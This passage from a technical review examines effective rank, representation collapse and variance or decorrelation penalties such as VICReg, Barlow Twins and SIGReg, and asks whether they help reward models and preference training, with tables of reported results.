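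How well effective rank tracks performance also depends on what the vectors are used for. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) covers 30 versions of CLIP, a system that learns to match images with captions. Larger text networks gave both the image and the text vectors a higher effective rank, in line with the accuracy of linear classifiers trained on the vectors. But as the title indicates, larger text networks can hurt zero-shot classification, in which CLIP matches images to written labels without further training.

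*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) trained 108 small language models and found effective rank "predictive but not deterministic" of performance on tasks. It measured effective rank in the weights of the layer that predicts the next token, not in the hidden states.

RankMe may be less useful for reward models than for self-supervised networks. A self-supervised network produces its vectors before anyone has chosen a task, so vectors that vary in many directions leave more options for a later classifier. A reward model already has its task and its head, so it may not need those extra directions.

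### Joint Reward Modeling

The most direct evidence on effective rank in a reward model comes from image editing. In *Joint Reward Modeling*, Yang, Long and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge how well an edited image follows an instruction, such as replacing a dog with a rabbit. They started from Qwen3-VL-8B, a language model that also accepts images, and added a special token to the end of the input. A reward head maps that token's hidden state to two scores, one for following the instruction and one for visual quality.

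Their method, JRM, trains the network on two losses at once:

L = (1 − α) · L_rank + α · L_language, with α = 0.7.

The ranking loss is a version of the Bradley–Terry loss that treats each score as uncertain. The language loss trains the network to reproduce written explanations of how good each edit is. GPT-5 wrote these explanations for 200,000 training samples after seeing each sample's images, instruction and score. After training, the model can score an edit using only the reward head, without generating any text.

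Yang and colleagues compared JRM with a model trained on the ranking loss alone and with three other controls. One learned to write neutral captions instead of explanations. Another received the same explanations as JRM, but shuffled so that they were paired with the wrong samples. The third received explanations that GPT-5 wrote without seeing the score. The benchmark columns show accuracy on two sets of human preferences. The last column shows how much the image-editing model OmniGen2 improved on the GEdit-Bench test after training on each reward.

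| Training signal | Effective rank | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2 | Gain on GEdit-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking only | 46.86 | 0.792 | 0.652 | 0.82 |
| Ranking and captions | 78.67 | 0.823 | 0.671 | 0.89 |
| Ranking and shuffled explanations | not reported | 0.683 | 0.592 | 0.49 |
| Ranking and explanations written without the score | not reported | 0.840 | 0.682 | not reported |
| JRM | 91.77 | 0.851 | 0.693 | 1.00 |

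Adding the explanations almost doubled the effective rank and raised accuracy on both benchmarks. On a second editing benchmark, the gain from policy training rose from 0.23 to 0.50. Three repeats of policy training with JRM gave similar gains, so the improvement in the editing model probably wasn't luck. When trained from a different base model, JRM scored 0.837 on EditReward-Bench, while another reward model with that base has a published score of 0.792.

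These results are good evidence that relevant explanations improve a reward model, but much weaker evidence that the higher rank caused the improvement. Predicting text requires a network to keep distinctions that a ranking loss doesn't need, so a language loss could raise the rank even if the reward head didn't use the extra directions. The explanations also gave the network new information about what was wrong with each edit. In the three runs with a reported rank, the rank and the information about the images rose together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

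The run with shuffled explanations could have helped to test whether a higher effective rank improves accuracy. It used the same training text as JRM, but the shuffled text gave no useful information about individual samples, and the run's accuracy was lower than with ranking alone. If its effective rank was also high, a high rank is clearly not enough to improve accuracy, whereas a low rank would somewhat strengthen the case for a link between the two. Yang and colleagues also trained models with α at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, but reported only their accuracy.

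The published figures also have a small inconsistency in the caption model's effective rank. For the ranking-only model and JRM, effective rank is the exponential of the reported entropy, but the caption model's entropy of 4.1023 would give 60.5, not the published 78.67. Either value lies between those of the other two models, so their order by effective rank doesn't change. The order by isotropy is different, because the caption model scores slightly higher than JRM (0.1223 against 0.1199) despite its lower accuracy.

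A better test would change the rank while keeping the training text the same. For example, a developer could train JRM with a narrow layer that passes only a few directions to the reward head. If accuracy stayed at 0.851, the other directions would not be necessary for that accuracy.

### Collapse over successive training stages

Developers often train a language model in several stages, for example on general instructions, then mathematics, then safety. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes running the same 12,000 texts through the model after each stage, so that changes in the measures can't come from changes in the texts. The paper divides the effective rank by the number of dimensions and gives these results for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The last column is the model's score after a short, fixed amount of training on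 a new task.

| After this stage | Effective rank ÷ dimensions | Average cosine similarity | Score on a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.74 | 0.08 | 71.0 |
| General instructions | 0.71 | 0.10 | 69.4 |
| Mathematics | 0.66 | 0.13 | 66.8 |
| Code | 0.63 | 0.15 | 64.9 |
| Safety | 0.58 | 0.19 | 60.7 |

If these figures are sound, each stage reduced the number of directions in use and made the model slower to learn something new. Some caution is warranted because much of the paper describes a plan for experiments. It does not name the training datasets or give coefficients for the regression that is supposed to show that collapse predicts later learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues also write that the score on the task being trained rises at every stage, but in their table it falls from 67.5 to 66.9 after the code stage.

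The table also can't show that the loss of rank caused the slower learning, since both could result from more training. Briefly training on general instructions again raised the rank to 0.64 and the score on a new task to 65.2, but it changed the training data as well as the rank. The study used language models, not reward models. Although its planned stages include training on preferences, the paper has no table of results after that stage. The study is therefore more useful as a design for an experiment than as evidence that preference training causes collapse.

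### Measuring the spread of scores

Score collapse needs its own measure, and the natural choice is the reward variance that Razin and colleagues study. For each prompt, it equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two random responses from the policy:

Var(r) = ½ · E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²].

A developer can estimate the variance of reward scores within prompts by drawing several responses to each prompt from the policy, computing the variance of their scores for each prompt, and averaging over prompts. Pooling all the scores first would be a mistake, because the result would include differences between prompts. If two responses to one prompt score 5.00 and 5.01, and two responses to another score −5.00 and −5.01, the variance of all four scores is about 25. The variance within each prompt, which is what helps the policy choose between responses, is only 0.000025.

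Razin and colleagues tested how reward variance affects learning with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and trained five reward models on different mixtures of response pairs written by the policy and pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth, compressed reward by moving the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order. The table shows three of the five trained models, the compressed reward and the true reward, after scaling to make their variances comparable.

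| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

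The compressed reward ranked every pair correctly, but the policy trained on it improved much more slowly than policies trained on less accurate rewards. Across the six reward models, the increase in true reward after one pass over the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. Razin and colleagues caution that the negative correlation does not hold in general. With only six models, one of them built to be both accurate and compressed, its value depends heavily on which models are compared. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94.

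High variance does not make a reward model good. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance also produced the largest increase in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise to match. Even in the first experiment, learned rewards had an advantage only early in training. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under a learned reward than under the true one, and sometimes fell.

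Researchers also measure the rank of tables of scores, which differs from the rank of the hidden states. Some reward models score every possible next token while a language model is writing. Their scores form a table with a row for each unfinished text and a column for each token. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, studied such models for reducing toxic language and controlling sentiment. The table's rank was usually below the model's 764 hidden dimensions and far below the number of tokens, although the model could fit tables of higher rank. A faster model that can produce only low-rank tables performed about equally well. The low rank was not a fault here, because it mainly reflected how simple the scores were.

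### The measures applied to Models A and B

Model A scores responses by length alone, while Model B keeps only an equally weighted sum of correctness, relevance and clarity. In the table below, we assume the attributes are normally distributed.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, participation ratio and stable rank | 4 | 1 |
| NRC1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Average squared cosine | 0.25 | 1 |
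| Variance of the score | 4 | 1 |
| Variance after scaling the scores | 1 | 1 |
| Random pairs in the right order | 50% | 100% |

Model A does better on every measure of the hidden state, even though it ranks responses no better than chance. Its scores also have a higher variance, but only because its head has larger weights. The variances are equal once both models' scores are on the same scale.

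The variances also change with the policy. If a policy always writes answers of the same length, Model A gives them all the same score, so the policy can learn nothing from it. Model B's scores still vary with the quality of the answers. A developer who measured reward variance only on a dataset with many different lengths would miss this.

The formula for the participation ratio can also count attributes instead of directions. With g_k for the score's linear reliance on attribute k, the count is

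(g₁² + g₂² + …)² / (g₁⁴ + g₂⁴ + …).

Model A's reliances are 0, 0, 0 and 2, which gives a count of 1. Model B's are 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and 0, which gives 3, so the order of the two models is the reverse of their order by effective rank. This count needs independent attributes on a common scale, and it can't include an attribute the developer hasn't thought to measure.

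## How do variance and decorrelation penalties work, and do they help outside self-supervised learning?

A developer who finds a low effective rank could try to raise it by adding a term to the training loss. A variance penalty keeps each hidden-state entry's spread above a floor, and a decorrelation penalty pushes the covariances or correlations between entries towards zero. The best-known versions come from self-supervised learning, where a useless solution can minimize the basic training loss perfectly. Reward model training has no such solution, so the case for using the penalties there is different and weaker.

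### Why matching two views can fail

The self-supervised method described earlier uses random cropping and colour changes to make two altered versions of each image, called views. The loss is the average squared distance between the two views' vectors, so the network should keep what the views share, such as the object in the picture. But the network can also bring the loss to zero by returning the same vector for every image.

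In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) call this complete collapse and distinguish it from dimensional collapse, in which the vectors fill only a few of the available dimensions. For example, suppose the network detects only whether a photograph shows an indoor or outdoor scene and copies the answer into every entry of its vector. Two crops of one photograph usually produce the same answer, so the loss is close to zero, but all the vectors lie on a line.

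Complete collapse is a much smaller danger for a reward model than for a self-supervised model. If every response has the same hidden state, the Bradley–Terry loss is 0.69 on every pair, and any distinction that helps predict the labels will lower it. Dimensional collapse is still possible, because hidden states need to vary along only one direction to produce different scores.

### What each VICReg term prevents

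Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, add a separate term to the loss for each kind of collapse. Let Z be a batch of n vectors with d entries each, and Z′ the vectors for the other views of the same images. The three terms are:

- invariance: s(Z, Z′) = (1/n) Σ ‖z_i − z′_i‖², the average squared distance between the two views' vectors;
- variance: v(Z) = (1/d) Σ max(0, 1 − √(C_jj + ε)), summed over the entries j;
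- covariance: c(Z) = (1/d) Σ C_jk², summed over all pairs of different entries j and k.

C is the covariance matrix of the vectors in the batch, so C_jj is the variance of entry j. The constant ε = 0.0001 prevents numerical problems. The total loss is 25s + 25[v(Z) + v(Z′)] + c(Z) + c(Z′).

The table applies the last two terms to vectors with two entries.

| Vectors in the batch | Variance penalty | Covariance penalty |
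|---|---|---|
| The same vector every time | 0.99 | 0 |
| Two identical entries, each with variance 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two identical entries, each with variance 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.0001 |
| Two independent entries, each with variance 1 | 0 | 0 |

The covariance penalty does not detect complete collapse, because entries that never vary have zero covariance. In the second case, both entries vary enough to satisfy the variance penalty but carry the same information. A decorrelation penalty alone is easy to evade, as the third row shows. Shrinking both entries to a tenth of their size cuts the covariance penalty by a factor of 10,000, although the entries are as redundant as before. In a reward model, multiplying the head's weights by ten could offset the shrinkage and leave every score unchanged.

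Bardes and colleagues put the floor on the standard deviation instead of the variance because a floor on the variance would push less and less strongly as the vectors approached a single point. For example, if an entry has the values a and −a in a batch of two, its standard deviation is a and its variance is a². A small change in a changes the standard deviation by the same amount however small a is, but changes the variance by only 2a times as much. The constant ε also weakens the push from the standard deviation floor once the standard deviation falls well below 0.01.

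Meeting the floor does not guarantee a high effective rank. The earlier version of Model A with variances of 1, 1, 1 and 100 has an effective rank of only 1.18, but its entries are uncorrelated and none is below the floor, so both penalties are zero.

VICReg applies its variance and covariance penalties to the output of an expander, three extra layers that turn the network's 2,048-entry representation into 8,192 entries. Developers discard the expander after training. Bardes and colleagues argue that decorrelating the outputs of this nonlinear expansion also reduces dependencies in the representation that a covariance would not detect. A penalty applied directly to a reward model's hidden state lacks this expansion step.

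### Barlow Twins

Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, control scale by normalising. They compute the correlation C_jk between entry j of the first view's vector and entry k of the second view's vector, over the batch, and minimise

Σ (1 − C_jj)² + λ Σ C_jk²,

where the second sum runs over different entries j and k, and λ = 0.005. The first term makes each entry agree between views, and the second makes different entries uncorrelated. Correlations don't depend on scale, so shrinking the vectors gains nothing.

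Zbontar and colleagues removed one term of the loss at a time and measured how accurately a linear classifier on the features sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The full loss gave 71.4%. Without the decorrelation term, accuracy fell to 57.3%, because the entries could then repeat one another. Without the agreement term, it was 0.1%, no better than guessing. Decorrelation alone puts no useful information into the vectors, since random numbers are also uncorrelated.

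Another run used covariances instead of correlations, so the scale could change. Its accuracy was 53.4%, compared with 71.2% for a similar network that used correlations. With longer training, Barlow Twins and VICReg both reached 73.2%, not far below the 76.5% of a network trained with labels.

Both methods estimate covariances or correlations from one batch at a time, so chance correlations within the batch increase the penalty. For d independent entries with variance 1 and a batch of n, VICReg's covariance penalty averages (d − 1)/(n − 1), even though the true covariances between entries are zero. With VICReg's 8,192 entries and batches of 2,048, that is about 4. For a reward model with a 4,096-entry hidden state and a batch of 256 responses, it is about 16. Much of the penalty's gradient would then act to reduce chance correlations in the batch.

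### From covariance to a whole distribution

Two entries can have zero covariance and still be dependent. Suppose the first entry has a standard normal distribution, and a fair coin flip decides whether the second equals the first or its negative. Both entries have variance 1 and their covariance is zero, so VICReg's variance and covariance penalties are both zero. But the first entry determines the second except for its sign, so the points form an X when the entries are plotted against each other.

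Balestriero and LeCun use this X as a test for their own penalty, SIGReg, which compares the vectors with an isotropic Gaussian, a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction. SIGReg has three steps:

1. Draw a set of random directions and project the vectors onto each direction a.
2. For each direction, compute the average of e^(i·t·(a·z)) over the batch at several values of t. For a standard normal distribution the result would be e^(−t²/2).
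3. Square the gap between the two, add it up over t with a weight for each value, and average over directions.

Cramér and Wold proved that two distributions are the same if their projections onto every direction match, which justifies the use of projections. In the example of the X, projecting onto the diagonal puts half the points at exactly zero, which would not happen with a normal distribution. LeJEPA trains a network on a weighted sum of SIGReg and a term for agreement between views. A ViT-H vision transformer trained this way on ImageNet reached 79% accuracy with a linear classifier.

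### Equal variance is best when the task is unknown

Balestriero and LeCun also argue that an isotropic Gaussian is the best target distribution for a network's vectors, because it minimizes the worst-case error when the tasks they will be used for are not known in advance.

Suppose the vectors have two directions and a total variance of 2, split either equally or as 1.9 and 0.1. If a developer fits a linear head by least squares, the total sampling error in its weights is proportional to the sum of the reciprocals of the variances. That sum is 2 for the equal split and about 10.5 for the unequal one, so the unequal split makes the error about five times as large.

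A penalty on large weights adds a second problem. With a penalty of 0.1 times the squared weights added to the average squared error, the head recovers this fraction of the correct weight:

| Direction that the task depends on | Equal variances (1 and 1) | Unequal variances (1.9 and 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 91% | 95% |
| Second | 91% | 50% |

If the task could depend on either direction, equal variances are the safer choice. Balestriero and LeCun prove that any unequal set of variances gives worse bias than equal variances on some task. For two kinds of nonlinear predictor, they show that the isotropic Gaussian is the unique best distribution under a fixed constraint on the covariance.

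A reward model's task is known during training. Balestriero and LeCun contrast their setting with supervised learning, where a network is used only for the task it was trained on. In the table, unequal variances do better if the labels depend on the first direction. The optimality result is therefore not a direct reason to make a reward model's hidden state isotropic.

There is a weaker argument for using these penalties in reward models. When correctness and length both fit the labels, a developer doesn't know which one the score should follow on the policy's future responses. Keeping both attributes easy to decode from the model's representation would at least make the score easier to correct later, provided someone obtains data that separate the two.

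### Disputes about SIGReg

SIGReg's gradient may be too weak when the vectors are already close to collapse. In *VISReg*, Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026) simulated collapse by shrinking a set of vectors and measured the gradients of several penalties. SIGReg's gradient faded as the vectors shrank, while the gradients of Barlow Twins and of their own method stayed strong. SIGReg's faded because, for values near zero, its gradient on each projected value is proportional to the value itself, so vectors a tenth of the size get a tenth of the gradient. Bardes and colleagues had avoided the same weakness by using the standard deviation.

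VISReg penalises scale and shape separately. Its scale term is the average of (1 − σ_j)², where σ_j is the standard deviation of entry j. Unlike VICReg's floor, this also penalises entries that vary too much. The version of Model A with one variance of 100 would have a scale penalty of 20.25 instead of zero. The shape term divides each entry by its standard deviation and projects the results onto random directions. It then sorts the values along each direction and compares them with the values expected from a normal distribution.

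The fading gradient did little harm in actual training. On their project page, Wu and colleagues report results on two difficult image datasets, one with many rare classes and one of galaxies.

| Method | Many rare classes (ImageNet-LT) | Galaxies (Galaxy10) |
|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | 32.00% | 80.50% |
| VISReg, standard weights | 32.11% | 80.51% |
| VISReg, more weight on shape | 35.14% | 80.76% |
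| VICReg | 33.08% | 79.93% |

SIGReg and the standard version of VISReg perform almost equally well, and VICReg beats both on the first dataset. Networks normally start with vectors that vary, so a penalty may only need to prevent collapse, not reverse it. The simulation would matter more for repairing a network that had already collapsed.

Das and Chaudhari (2026) raise two other objections in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*. The first is that SIGReg often fails to detect missing dimensions. They confined batches of 256 vectors, each with 64 entries, to fewer dimensions, then adjusted the vectors to minimize SIGReg. At the usual 5% threshold, every batch that varied in only 48 dimensions passed the test, as did 90% of those that varied in only 32.

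More random directions did not help, but a larger batch did. If the vectors fill r of d dimensions equally, the variance along a random direction itself varies from one direction to another, by

2(d − r) / (r(d + 2)).

The test must distinguish this effect from ordinary sampling error, which is about 2/n for a batch of n. With d = 64 and r = 48, the effect is 0.010 and the sampling error at n = 256 is 0.008, so the two are hard to tell apart. At n = 1,024 the sampling error falls to 0.002, and SIGReg rejected the batches. The problem grows with vector size. If a reward model's 4,096-entry hidden state used only 1,024 dimensions, the effect would be 0.0015, about a fifth of the sampling error in a batch of 256.

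Their second objection is to the isotropic Gaussian target itself. They argue that isotropy is best only when judged by the worst-case task, and that natural tasks have structure that can favour unequal variances. The target also conflicts with the loss term that makes views agree. When two views of an ambiguous image point in different directions, the network can reduce the distance between them by shortening both vectors. Ambiguous images then have shorter vectors than clear ones, whereas in an isotropic Gaussian a vector's length is independent of its direction.

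Das and Chaudhari tested this by splitting the target into three parts: the right distribution of lengths, evenly spread directions, and independence between the two. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, SIGReg gave 78.9% accuracy, using all three parts gave 80.0%, and leaving out independence gave 81.0%. PolarReg, a refined version without the independence part, beat VISReg by 1.8 points on the full ImageNet and matched it with far fewer passes over the data.

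PolarReg still spreads directions evenly, so these results don't support letting features collapse. The limit on detection also applies to reward models, because it depends only on the number of dimensions and the batch size. The conflict between the terms doesn't transfer directly, because reward models have no agreement term.

### The penalties in supervised training

Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues tried a decorrelation penalty with ordinary labels in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations* (2015), several years before VICReg. Their penalty, DeCov, is half the sum of the squared covariances between different entries of a hidden layer. It has no variance term, so setting the layer's weights to zero would minimise it, and the classification loss has to prevent that.

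The gradient of DeCov on entry j for one example is

(1/n) Σ C_jk (h_k − μ_k),

summed over the other entries k, where h_k is the value of entry k for that example and μ_k its average over the batch. Entry j therefore changes most on examples where a correlated entry is far from its average. Two entries that differ from their averages only on pictures of cats, for instance, will mostly push each other apart on those pictures.

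The table shows accuracy on new images for two small datasets and for ImageNet, with and without dropout.

| Dataset | Neither | Dropout | DeCov | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.24% | 77.45% | 79.72% | 79.75% |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.52% | 43.55% | 40.34% | 45.10% |
| ImageNet | 58.67% | 58.95% | 58.85% | 59.08% |

On CIFAR-10, DeCov raised accuracy by 4.5 points and lowered accuracy on the training images from 100% to 89%, so the network memorised less. On ImageNet, where the architecture overfitted much less to begin with, DeCov gained only 0.2 points. The penalty seems to help most when a network would otherwise memorise its training set. A model trained with a single pass over a large preference dataset has less opportunity to memorise it.

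All of these networks started from random weights. When Cogswell and colleagues added DeCov while fine-tuning networks that had already learned ImageNet with dropout, accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. They found similar results on other tasks and suggested that DeCov may work against features learned with dropout. Reward models are also fine-tuned, so this negative result is more relevant to them than the gains on CIFAR-10.

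Zhu, Evtimova and colleagues (2023), in *Variance-Covariance Regularization Improves Representation Learning*, added VICReg's variance and covariance penalties to supervised training, without its invariance term. Their method, VCReg, applies the penalties to the output of each block of the network as well as the last layer. They trained image classifiers on ImageNet, froze them, and then trained new linear classifiers on top for eight other datasets, including ones of food, cars and aircraft.

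| Network | Average accuracy without VCReg | With VCReg |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62.33% | 67.96% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 72.44% | 73.40% |
| ViT-Base-32 | 64.20% | 65.19% |

VCReg's gain for ResNet-50 is large, but more than 80% of it comes from the cars, aircraft and flowers datasets. DeCov raised the same network's average by only 0.5 points. VCReg raised the average for the two newer architectures by about one point.

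In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 with only 20 broad labels, then trained a linear classifier on its frozen features to distinguish the 100 narrower classes. VCReg raised accuracy on the narrow classes from 60.7% to 72.9%, and by between 4.9 and 9.7 points on five subsets of ImageNet. The penalties helped the network keep distinctions that the broad labels did not require. A single score likewise does not require a reward model to represent how correctness differs from clarity, so penalties of this kind could make a hidden state like Model B's more useful for later tasks.

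A direct measure of collapse is the spread of hidden states within a class relative to the distance between classes. VCReg doubled this ratio from 0.28 to 0.56, so the classes were further from collapsing to points.

The gains were much smaller on the task used for training, and Zhu and colleagues describe them as modest. When they fine-tuned video networks to recognise actions, with the penalties on only the last layer, accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.8 points. They chose the penalty strength by accuracy on validation data. This setup resembles reward-model training more closely than the transfer experiments do, although the networks still had to distinguish many classes, whereas a reward model produces one score.

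### Better transfer is not resistance to spurious attributes

A hidden state that transfers well keeps information that the current head may not use. To resist a spurious attribute, the current head must give that attribute little weight. Model A meets only the first requirement. The four entries of its hidden state are independent and have variance 1, so VICReg's variance and covariance penalties are both zero, but the model's score depends only on length.

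The penalties depend only on the covariance matrix of the hidden state, so they don't affect the head directly, but they could still influence which weights it learns. Suppose correctness and length are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlate at 0.8, and annotators choose the more correct answer regardless of length. If each attribute has its own entry in the hidden state and the head starts from zero, the first training step gives length 0.8 times the weight of correctness, because the chosen answers are also longer on average.

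A decorrelated hidden state might instead contain

e₁ = (correctness + length)/√3.6 and e₂ = (correctness − length)/√0.4.

These entries are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The first step gives them weights in the ratio 0.95 to 0.32, and 0.95e₁ + 0.32e₂ equals correctness. Decorrelation has removed the weight on length that a short training run might otherwise have left.

This works because the labels indicate which feature to reward. If annotators also favour longer responses, the head will learn that preference just as quickly. If correctness and length differ by the same amount in every pair, e₂ is the same for both responses and the labels provide no information about it. The difference between correctness and length also varies less than their sum, so rescaling the two to equal variance magnifies any noise in the difference three times as much as noise in the sum.

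Cogswell and colleagues came closest to testing for a spurious attribute. They made images of two handwritten digits side by side and trained a network to name both. In the training images, whenever the left digit was between 0 and 4, the right digit was between 5 and 9. The test images had no such link, so a network that used one digit to guess the other would make mistakes.

| Training method | Left digit | Right digit |
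|---|---|---|
| Neither | 97.94% | 96.75% |
| Dropout | 98.45% | 97.39% |
| DeCov | 98.74% | 97.99% |

Switching from dropout to DeCov gained 0.6 points on the right digit, for which the misleading link was stronger, and only 0.3 on the left. The DeCov paper concludes from this that DeCov corrects the misleading link best. But the right digit also had more errors to remove. Relative to no penalty, DeCov cut the error rate by 38% on the right and 39% on the left, so the stronger link does not seem to have made DeCov more effective. The experiment was not repeated without a link, and a general reduction in overfitting could explain both gains.

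The misleading cue was also weak, because each digit can already be identified from its pixels. Length can be a much stronger cue to a preference label, and correctness can be much harder to recognise than a handwritten digit.

Zhu and colleagues tested VCReg with a three-layer network on a two-class dataset of points in a plane, taken from research on gradient starvation. Over ten runs, VCReg produced a decision boundary that followed the shapes of the two classes better than those produced by the usual remedies. They think it is reasonable to conclude that VCReg can reduce gradient starvation. Their transfer benchmarks don't test this, because a network can do better on cars and flowers without relying any less on a misleading background in its original task.

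### The penalties in reinforcement learning

An agent that learns from pixels must learn to interpret what it sees as well as how to act, and researchers often add a self-supervised loss to speed up learning. One such method, Self-Predictive Representations (SPR), trains the agent to predict its own future hidden states. *Uncovering RL Integration in SSL Loss* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2024) replaced SPR's matching loss with Barlow Twins or VICReg and left most of the agent unchanged.

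The first experiments used Atari 100k, a video game benchmark that allows an agent only a little play. Scores are relative to a human player, and the main average leaves out the best and worst quarters of results. Barlow Twins scored 0.320 and VICReg 0.289. The Barlow Twins score was within 5% of the original SPR's. The original SPR gives more weight to surprising experiences and leaves out the ends of games, two adjustments specific to reinforcement learning. Without them, its score fell by 18%.

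The order changed in a set of simulated control tasks, where VICReg did best, slightly ahead of a more elaborate version of SPR, and Barlow Twins and SPR were about equal. So neither penalty was better in general. Çağatan and Akgün also cite a 2023 study by Li and colleagues, in which adding self-supervised losses gave no significant improvement over simply altering the input images during training.

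These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the variance or covariance penalty, because switching to VICReg changes the whole loss. They also show that a batch-based penalty can be fragile. When Çağatan and Akgün removed the ends of games from the batches, the Barlow Twins agent's score fell to −0.011, worse than random play, while the VICReg agent's fell only to 0.279. The researchers think the changing batch size disrupted the normalisation that the Barlow Twins loss depends on. Preference training can have a similar problem if the number of responses in a batch varies.

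Reinforcement learning agents also face changing data, because their own behaviour determines what they see next. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (Arnez and Gomez-Villa, 2026) reports that Pasand and colleagues (2026) used an isotropic-Gaussian penalty to stabilise deep reinforcement learning when conditions change. According to the paper, the penalty reduced both representational collapse and plasticity loss, a decline in a network's ability to keep learning. A reward model repeatedly retrained on a changing policy's responses faces a similar challenge, so the penalty may be more promising there than in a single training run on fixed preferences.

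Results from fixed datasets are less encouraging. In the offline reinforcement learning study described earlier, adding a loss term raised the rank of the value networks but did not improve the agents' performance. The rewards in all these experiments came from the game or simulator. A richer hidden state could help an agent predict such a reward, but the experiments did not test whether it would stop a learned reward from favouring the wrong attribute.

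## What do such penalties do to preference and reward models?

A reward model can satisfy the variance and decorrelation penalties without changing any of its scores, so the penalties can affect scores only by changing how the model trains. Few experiments have tested whether they do in models trained on preferences. The closest experiment added a decorrelation penalty to DPO. Others constrained a reward model's hidden states or weights in different ways.

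### The same scores at zero penalty

Suppose the covariance matrix Σ of the hidden state h has full rank, so h varies at least slightly in every direction. A whitening map is a matrix W that makes the entries of h′ = Wh uncorrelated, each with variance 1. One choice is W = Σ^(−1/2). If the head changes from w to w′ = W⁻ᵀw, where W⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of W, the new score is

w′·h′ = wᵀW⁻¹Wh = w·h.

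Every score and the Bradley–Terry loss stay the same, but VICReg's variance and covariance penalties are now zero. Adding these penalties to the loss therefore does not rule out any way of scoring responses, provided the layers below the head can apply W. Inserting a trainable linear layer before the head ensures that they can.

The earlier example with a correlation of 0.8 between correctness and length shows how little the penalties constrain. Its decorrelated entries were e₁, proportional to correctness plus length, and e₂, proportional to correctness minus length. Two heads on this hidden state give:

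- 0.95e₁ + 0.32e₂ = correctness
- 0.95e₁ − 0.32e₂ = length

Both penalties are zero in either case, although the first score ignores length and the second consists only of length. Model A satisfies both penalties without whitening.

Whitening cannot create missing directions, so a network whose four entries all carry Model B's single value would be penalized. But the network could avoid the penalty by filling three of the entries with anything that varies, such as the prompt's topic or the first letter of the response, and giving them no weight in the head. The effective rank would rise from 1 to 4 without changing any score. Computing the penalties on differences between responses to the same prompt would exclude the topic, but not the first letter.

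### How the penalties could still help

The results of Zhu and colleagues suggest that the penalties may preserve information that a later head could use. A pretrained network already represents many properties of a text, and keeping some of them may be the easiest way to fill the extra directions. But the penalties don't favour information about correctness over information about topic.

The penalties may also change what the head learns first. In an earlier example, correctness and length predicted the labels equally well, but length varied three times as much and supplied 90% of every margin after the first steps. Putting both features on the same scale would cut length's share to 50%. A penalty on any departure from a standard deviation of 1, like the one in VISReg, would do this, but VICReg's floor would not, because standard deviations of 1 and 3 both satisfy it.

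Whitening also changes the effect of weight decay on the head. Before whitening, weight decay favours directions in which the hidden state already varies widely, because they need only small weights. Afterwards,

‖w′‖² = wᵀΣw,

which is the variance of the score. Weight decay then treats all directions alike. This removes an advantage that length might have had, but adds no evidence that length is the wrong thing to reward.

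Barlow Twins also needs two views of each example. The chosen and rejected responses are unsuitable as views because the agreement term would pull their hidden states together while the ranking loss pushed their scores apart.

### Decorrelated Policy Optimization

DPO trains a policy directly on preference pairs, but the policy also defines a reward. Rearranging the formula for the optimal KL-penalised policy gives

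r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a constant for each prompt.

The constant cancels when DPO takes the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt and puts it into the Bradley–Terry loss. If β is 0.1 and the policy doubles the chosen response's probability and halves the rejected one's, the difference is 0.1 × log 4 ≈ 0.14. Researchers call this an implicit reward model, in contrast to an explicit one with its own reward head.

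Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, added a decorrelation penalty to this loss and named the method Decorrelated Policy Optimization (DecPO):

L = L_DPO + 0.0001 · ‖zzᵀ − I‖².

Here z holds normalised activations from inside one of the network's blocks, I is the identity matrix, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The aim was to encourage units that each respond to a single concept.

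The trained models were two versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and one of Llama 3 with 8 billion. In the toxicity test, the model had to continue a toxic prompt without being toxic or refusing. In the reframing test, it had to offer a positive thought about a situation. In the sycophancy test, it had to avoid simply agreeing with a user's stated views. GPT-3.5 judged each output with a yes or no. The table also includes an L1 penalty, which discourages large activations.

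| Model and test | DPO | DPO with L1 penalty | DecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base, toxicity | 44.0 | 50.0 | 56.0 |
| Llama 2 base, reframing | 45.6 | 47.8 | 53.3 |
| Llama 2 base, sycophancy | 11.1 | 13.3 | 22.2 |
| Llama 2 chat, toxicity | 30.0 | 28.0 | 43.0 |
| Llama 2 chat, reframing | 69.5 | 62.8 | 75.8 |
| Llama 2 chat, sycophancy | 68.0 | 67.0 | 74.0 |
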